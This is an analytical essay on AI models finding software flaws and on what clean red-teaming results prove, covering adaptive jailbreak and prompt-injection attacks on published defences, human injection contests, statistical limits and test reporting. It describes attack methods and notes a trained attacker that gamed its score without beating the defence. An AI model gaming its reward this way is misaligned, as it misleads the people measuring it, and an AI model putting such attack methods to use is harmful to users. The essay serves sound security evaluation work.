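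There is better evidence that language models can find flaws that fuzzers miss. Several of Mozilla's published reports describe ways to escape Firefox's *sandbox*, which confines each website to a process with few privileges. Mozilla says fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding such flaws. Another report describes a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a web page's table has so many rows that the row count doesn't fit in the space reserved for it. This mistake is similar to the one in FFmpeg, and both are new examples of a kind of error programmers have known about for decades.

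One of Mozilla's repairs also worked against a whole class of attacks. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with templates that the privileged part of the browser uses to create objects. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each route separately. It later saw in its logs that language models had tried many times to tamper with the templates and failed.

Fuzzers were still finding bugs, however. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 from all sources in a typical month of 2025. About 37 of the 423 came from fuzzing and other older techniques, more than the usual monthly total a year earlier. Another 37 or so came from other language models in the same system as Mythos.

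### A better model or a bigger budget?

It's hard to tell how much of the rise in April was due to Mythos. Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own improved techniques for using them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. To measure the model's effect separately, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 in the newer system, on the same code and with the same budget.

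The same problem affects industry-wide figures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

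Epoch AI therefore judged it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantages were more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Those advantages would save developers a lot of work, but wouldn't help them find new kinds of failures.

The evidence is much stronger for *exploiting* flaws, that is, turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). In a test by Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for known Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that this ability worried Anthropic most.

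An exploit for a known flaw can change how seriously a developer takes the flaw, even though it isn't a new kind of failure. The working FreeBSD exploit showed that a standard defence didn't apply there, though Carlini and colleagues might have expected from reading the code that the defence would block any attack.

Another of their tests comes closer to comparing how well models find flaws. They gave three models one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150–175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 once. Mythos caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, at least twice as many as either of the other models. It also reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets.

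Mythos reached level 5 ten times and Opus never did, which could reflect a difference either in what the models can do or in how quickly they do it. If Opus were three-tenths as likely as Mythos to reach level 5 on a given run, its expected number of successes in 7,000 runs would be three, with about a 5% chance of none. Opus, the older model, might therefore have reached level 5 with a few times as many runs. The test also mixes finding flaws with exploiting them, and the same number of runs may not cost the same for both models.

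### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Other researchers tested whether weaker models could find the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Each model had eight tries with the whole file that contained the flaw, then eight with only the faulty function within it. The table shows how often the main finding of three leading models was at least partly right.

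| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

None of the five models fully explained either flaw when it had to search the whole file. The scoring was strict, though, and Opus did identify the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file tries, but only after naming a different flaw. With only eight tries, a model with a 30% chance of success per try would also fail all eight about 6% of the time. Semgrep didn't test Mythos, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how often Mythos failed on these files, so the size of the gap between Mythos and the five models is unknown.

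Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which competes with Anthropic in finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that small, cheap models can do much of the same analysis. He gave eight of them the faulty FreeBSD function with some context, and all eight recognised the flaw. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the full explanation and another got part of it.

After a reader asked about false alarms, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. In three runs each, they had reported a flaw in the faulty version all 18 times, and they reported one in the repaired version 12 times out of 18.

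An alarm from these models was therefore only 1.5 times as likely for faulty code as for repaired code. If one function in 1,000 contained such a flaw, and the models raised false alarms on the others at the same rate as on repaired code, only about one alarm in 667 would be real. A tester who chooses the right function in advance has already done most of the search and removed nearly all the chances for a false alarm. Success in this kind of test shows that a model can recognise a flaw, but not that it would have found it. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

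In *System Over Model*, Fort then wrote a simple program to make the models search. It has a cheap model describe each file, look for flaws in it, and critique its own findings over several rounds. He first tried it on the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18.

Semgrep's models mostly failed to find the same flaw in a whole file, so a good search system can make up for some of a model's weakness. But Fort had tuned his prompts to common classes of flaw, including this one, and he ran this test after Anthropic had published the answer.

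Fort's most convincing test was run without a known answer to check against. The program scanned about 35,000 files from the kernel of FreeBSD, the core of the operating system, in ten hours and reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and found that several were real. One was a memory error that seems to have been there for 26 years, though its severity was still uncertain. All of the experiments cost less than $100 in total.

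Cheap models can therefore find some old flaws without being told where to look. But when Fort tried the program on 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful, and some were missed by every model he tried.

### Professionals, agents and hints

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising language model to direct others. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws in ten hours and came second overall on a score combining severity and difficulty.

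Although the ten professionals were similar, they found 49 different flaws between them, and no individual found more than 13. Most of the flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports.

Some of the differences between people and ARTEMIS came from their tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows computers through a web page with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor problems and moved on. ARTEMIS did better on an old server. Six professionals had found a flaw in a newer server of the same type, but none found it in the old one because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS loaded the page with a text-based tool and exploited the flaw.

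Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. For each flaw, they tried five levels of hint, from a detailed description to only the computer's name, and allowed up to two hours per level. ARTEMIS found each of the four flaws with at least one level of hint. With only the computer's name, it found at most one. A flaw that exposed passwords through a login page required the most detailed hint.

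Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS was limited mainly by failing to notice signs of a flaw, since it could carry out the attack once it was given hints about what to look for. It also tended to report a minor problem on a computer and then move on, much as one model in Erdem's 400 penetration tests often stopped too early. But Lin's team tested only four of the missed flaws, with one try at each level of hint. More runs without hints might also have found them, in which case the hints only helped ARTEMIS find them sooner.

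Exploiting a flaw can also be harder than finding it. A 2025 agent could carry out these four attacks, whereas Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit Firefox flaws it already knew about. A stronger model may therefore add little on a network full of unnoticed flaws that are easy to exploit, but a great deal on a browser with several layers of defence.

### Flaws that Mythos missed

The transfer tool curl, which runs on billions of devices, was a hard test for Mythos because curl's developers had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that only one was real and that its severity was low. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had.

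Curl still had flaws after Mythos scanned it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, after a community effort to find them. At least the oldest was already in the code at the time of the scan. Fort says that AISLE found six new curl vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed.

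In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort makes a broader case from public records. After Anthropic searched FreeBSD, AISLE found three more vulnerabilities that the project's security team confirmed. In its April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with finding one. AISLE had also found that one and reported it 63 days before Anthropic did. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE can match Mythos at writing exploits.

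These records show that real flaws remained after Mythos's searches, but not that Mythos was unable to find them. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each one searched, and Anthropic still had thousands of findings to disclose. Another Mythos scan might also have found some of the remaining flaws. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by Tenable, a security company that tested the model for more than 500 hours, reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

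A test with known answers avoids some of these problems. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an ID number. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, but in the upper half for the share of its reports that were correct. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once and Semgrep scored its answers differently. Still, the best model for exploiting flaws is not necessarily the best at finding every kind.

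*Beyond Fable*, from the security consultancy SRLabs, found that several models together reported far more flaws than any one of them, and that each was good at finding different kinds. To show that the gain comes from differences between the models, a tester would have to compare running two models once each with running one model twice, because a second run of the same model would also add findings.

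The overlap between two searchers can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If the first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if two searchers each find 20 flaws and ten of those are the same, the estimated total is 40. If only one is the same, the estimated total is 400. Ecologists use the same method when they mark the animals in one catch and count how many marked animals are in the next.

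Mozilla has seen a recent increase in duplicate security reports for Firefox. This could mean that relatively few flaws are left, or that many researchers now use similar models and keep finding the same things. The formula for estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches assumes that the searches are independent. If the same flaws are easy for both searchers to find, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A flaw that neither can notice won't affect the overlap.

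## What a clean result from a weaker attacker shows

A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the target may have few flaws or the attacker may have been unable to find them. One way to tell is to test the same target again with a stronger attacker, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did in *The Attacker Moves Second* for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

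### Twelve defences tested twice

Some of the defences add warnings to the model's instructions. Others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Their developers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attackers that had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defence. Most of the published ASRs, here the share of test goals the attacker achieved, were close to zero.

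Nasr and colleagues used attackers that could see how each defence responded and adjust. These included a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human contestants. They broke all 12 defences, with an attack success rate above 90% against most of them. They checked the successes by hand, partly because the trained attacker had sometimes learned to earn a high score without beating the defence.

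Nasr and colleagues tried one standard prompt injection on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 80 simulated workplace and travel scenarios. The injection never worked, even when the model had no defence. The search attacker then succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and in between 47% and 81% depending on which of seven defences they added. A developer who had used only the standard injection might have concluded that the model didn't need a defence.

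The search attacker also had a bigger budget, up to 800 attempts per scenario, but it rarely needed that many. In the scenarios where it broke undefended GPT-5 Mini, it took a median of 58 attempts, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

### New failures or old ones?

The stronger attackers seem to have exploited known weaknesses more thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough when the attacker applied them carefully and adapted them to the defence. The same types of attack that worked against undefended models also worked against defences that only add instructions. The team looked through the search attacker's strategies and noticed none that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

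That was a quick look at techniques, though, and the team didn't sort the failures by cause, so some old techniques may have exposed new failure classes. The paper supports the narrower conclusion that the published success rates mostly measured how weak the original attacks were. The defences stopped particular texts without fixing the flaws behind them.

The original tests still couldn't have found these failures. A fixed list can't produce an attack that isn't on it, so running the list a thousand times would have added very little. The attacker in a particular test may therefore be unable to produce an attack that researchers already know about.

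A larger and more varied list of attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. AI4I (2026), an Italian AI research institute, tried about 50,000 attacks built from fixed templates on each frontier model it tested, and at most 0.2% of them worked. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions. But 0.2% is still up to 100 successes per model, so the templates may have reached some of the same failures, though much more slowly than the adaptive attackers.

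### What people add

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This compares one run of the search attacker with the combined results of many people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker. The researchers think that several independent runs would have helped the search attacker a lot, because its results varied greatly from run to run.

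People also learn as they go and choose how hard to try, so their success rates are hard to interpret. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini model and 23.8% worked after the organisers added a filter. A filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so it's more likely that different people took part or that they had learned from earlier challenges. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red beat people by 84% to 13%, but it used scenarios from a different contest and probably counted each human attack separately, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

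That other contest, run by Dziemian and colleagues, provides more evidence about human attackers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant harmful instructions for 13 models without the user noticing, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contest's main advantage over a single attacker was probably the variety of its participants. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these groups each came from a single person. One contestant's template succeeded 63 times, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and a smaller contest could easily have missed it.

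Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. The models stayed breakable, but people may not have kept finding new classes of failure, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and contestants could reuse a working attack in another scenario. Some of the sharpest rises came when somebody found a template that worked widely. A curve counting new classes of failure in the same contest might have flattened early.

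The contest also produced a clean result from weaker attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded on each model and reran them on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although people had broken Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that successful attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses. But the attacks may just be more polished versions of the same ideas, since only a polished attack would have worked on Opus.

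People influence automated tests too, because somebody has to tell the attacker what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, such as length and how precisely they named a harm. They then gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models.

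Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when their instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The effect of naming a precise target depended on the model and the harm. Against the best-protected model, GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for instructions that named a specific weapon. Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model being attacked (1.31).

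The result for examples is less certain because the 45 versions came from only five templates that also differed in other ways. The experiment had no human red-teamers and measured success rates instead of counting failure classes. But the exact figures don't affect Feffer and colleagues' main practical point that a test can't show a harm is absent if the attacker was never instructed to look for it.

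### How much a run without successes rules out

A single confirmed failure proves that the failure exists. A run with no failures gives only an upper limit on how often they occur. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

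$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 attempts without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of tests with 3,000 attempts would produce at least one success.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attacks, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%, so the same attacker with the same budget might still break one in every 43 similar scenarios. More attempts in the same 129 scenarios wouldn't lower this limit, because they wouldn't test any new scenarios. The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will face, which is rarely true of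 a test set.

Even a 0.1% success rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance, the tester would need to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The limit also applies to an average success rate. Suppose a tester tries each of 300 harmful requests ten times, and the target is vulnerable to only one of them, which gets through 20% of the time. The average success rate is 0.07%, and the test has an 11% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who wanted that one request answered would succeed on about one try in five.

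The judge matters as well. If it misses half of all successes, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

But the main weakness of the limit is that it covers only the attacker used in the test. If the standard injection ran once in each of Nasr and colleagues' 80 scenarios, its clean result against GPT-5 Mini would give a limit of about 4%. The search attacker succeeded 75% of the time in the same scenarios. Both figures can be correct because a success rate depends on both the attacker and the target. If either changes, the old limit no longer applies.

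The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues gives a better limit because so many different people took part. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly, and never broke it in 24 of the 37 scenarios. For a typical scenario among those 24, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.9% per attempt. The true limit is higher because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other and so aren't independent.

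### What the overlap between two attackers reveals

The overlap formula for software flaws also works for failure classes. Suppose attacker A finds 20 classes, attacker B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. B found 12 of A's 20 classes, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the classes that A missed, then B's 15 are also about 60% of the total, which must be about 25:

$$\frac{20\times15}{12}=25$$

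Together, the two attackers have found 23 classes, so about two remain.

To make this calculation, a reader needs to know how many classes only A found, how many only B found, and how many both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a statistics paper on quality control, requires the same three counts for two inspectors checking products. In this example, the counts are eight, three and 12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the two missing classes.

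Classes that neither A nor B can find don't affect these counts. If there were 25 more such classes, the estimate would still be 25, but the true total would be 50.

Classes that are hard but not impossible for both attackers to find distort the estimate nearly as much. Suppose a target has 20 easy classes, each of which either attacker has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, each of which either has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each attacker finds 21 classes and they share 16.5, so the estimated total is about 27. Together they have found 25 or 26, so the estimate implies that about one class is left, when there are actually 24 or 25.

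Two versions of the same language model are likely to have this problem, because they were trained on similar data and may easily find the same failures. A person and a model, or a language model and a fuzzer, are a better pair. If the attackers specialize in different things, however, the estimate is too high instead. A text-only attacker and an image-only attacker may find no classes in common, in which case the formula gives an infinite total.

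Estimates from a single attacker's log, such as Good–Turing and Chao1, can't detect that attacker's blind spots either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own use of Chao's formula to estimate what a search with language models has yet to find.

### When more attempts can replace a stronger attacker

How useful a clean result is depends on what a stronger attacker would do differently. Suppose it's just faster, and on any attempt it is at most *s* times as likely as the weak attacker to hit any given failure class. If the weak attacker has no successes in *n* attempts, the stronger attacker's success rate is below about

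$$\frac{3s}{n}$$

With *n* = 3,000 and *s* = 10, this is 1%. The tester needs 30,000 attempts from the weak attacker to bring it down to 0.1%. If each of those costs a tenth as much as an attempt by the strong attacker, the test costs the same as 3,000 strong attempts and is equally informative, so a weak attacker with a larger budget is an adequate substitute.

If the stronger attacker can find a class of failure that the weaker one never finds, no value of *s* is large enough. A clean result from the weaker attacker then gives no limit for the stronger one, however long the weaker one runs.

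Nobody knows *s* in advance, but a tester can get some idea of it from known failures. For example, a developer could take 20 failure classes that strong attackers found in an older model and see how many the weak attacker finds in that model with 50 times as many attempts. If it finds all 20, a clean result on the new model deserves some trust, at least against attackers like those. If it finds 15 and never comes close to the other five, the tester knows which kinds of failure a clean result from this attacker doesn't cover.

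This check uses failures that some attacker has already found, so it can't measure the gap between the weak attacker and one that nobody has built yet. It also depends on the two models having similar flaws. If a developer has fixed all 20 classes, the target's remaining failures may be of a different kind and harder to find.

The tester must also decide which budgets count as realistic. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can defeat it by running ordinary graphics processors for a day. By that standard, a test with a few hundred attempts is far too small, even if the tester's attacker differs from a real one only in speed.

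### What a test report should state

A reader needs more than a success rate to make any of these calculations. The table lists what a report would have to include.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The attacker, its instructions, its access to the target and what it knew about the defences | A success rate applies only to that attacker |
| The number of scenarios, the attempts in each, and the computing time | The 3/*n* limit depends on these numbers |
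| Failure classes found, with duplicates removed and the sorting method explained | 1,000 successes may have one cause |
| The discovery curve | A curve that is still rising means that more of the same testing would find more |
| Classes found by each attacker alone and by both | These give the two-attacker estimate |
| The date, the version tested and what would trigger a new test | A new attacker or a new version can make the result obsolete |

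Wei and colleagues proposed similar measures in 2025, including the number of unique, validated failures found per unit of time, the share of failures that recur on a second try, and the false-positive rate in an expert audit. They also measure how far each finding is from published attacks, but not the overlap between attackers.

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 breaks down prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, a result that on its own would have made the model look immune. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

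The number of attempts can change the result just as much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. If every goal had been equally hard, 100 independent attempts would have raised the rate to 99%, so some goals were evidently much harder than others, which the first-attempt average doesn't show.

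Even a good clean result can go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.5 had held at 0% after 200 attempts in computer-use tests. The next release, Opus 4.6, had a much higher figure with a graphical interface. The newer model may have been easier to attack, or the attacker or the test may have changed. To find out, someone would have to run the newer test on the older model.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 identifies its automated attacker as Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, and gives Shade's success rates with and without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports more than 700,000 GPU hours spent on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. That is a far more serious effort than most academic tests, but a reader can't turn GPU hours into a 3/*n* limit without knowing the number of attempts.

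A report should also mention whether the attacker helped to train the target, as GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6, because that makes a low failure rate less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes outside red-teaming and a section on possible blind spots in its automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The weight of that result depends on who looked, for how long, and what else they found.

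The figures quoted here from these cards are success rates and budgets. They don't measure how many different ways an attacker succeeded, or whether a second attacker would have found the same failures. A developer that already keeps its successful attacks could add a discovery curve and overlap counts fairly easily, although sorting the failures into classes would take some work.

A better attacker is as good a reason to retest a model as a new version of the model, because attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and that gap can grow while the target stays the same. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked, then ran new searches with its latest attackers. Rerunning old jailbreaks can show whether earlier fixes still work, but finding unknown failures requires new searches.

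*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the test current. But a lower success rate in a later round could then reflect harder scenarios rather than more robust models, and some of the older models would have to take part again to separate the two explanations.

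### Cost and secrecy

A strong attacker doesn't always need a huge budget. Few developers can afford 700,000 GPU hours, and a small company might reasonably object that such standards would leave testing to the largest laboratories. But the search attacker used by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of between 13 and 110 attempts to first succeed across the models and defences they tested. Rewriting an attacker's instructions also costs almost nothing, and experiments by Feffer and colleagues suggest that it can change the results considerably.

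Developers can also share the cost of testing. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues had $40,000 in prizes, about 15 cents per attempt or $4.60 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models and organising the event. Several developers and government institutes supported the contest and received data from it. A small developer that still can't afford a strong attacker can at least state how weak its own attacker was and avoid describing the model as robust.

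The other objection is that publishing strong attackers would help criminals. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, which protects users but also prevents outsiders from checking what it can and can't find. Nasr and colleagues reply that keeping attack methods secret is more dangerous, since developers would continue to release defences that only look secure. Their argument is stronger for methods than for trained attackers, because a criminal would still have to put a published method into practice but could use a model like GPT-Red immediately.

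Testers can also publish results without publishing the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues released their test software, along with 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full dataset only to the British and American government institutes. An outside company such as Gray Swan can run the same private attacker on several developers' models so readers can compare the results. Developers can report every item in the table without publishing a working attack.
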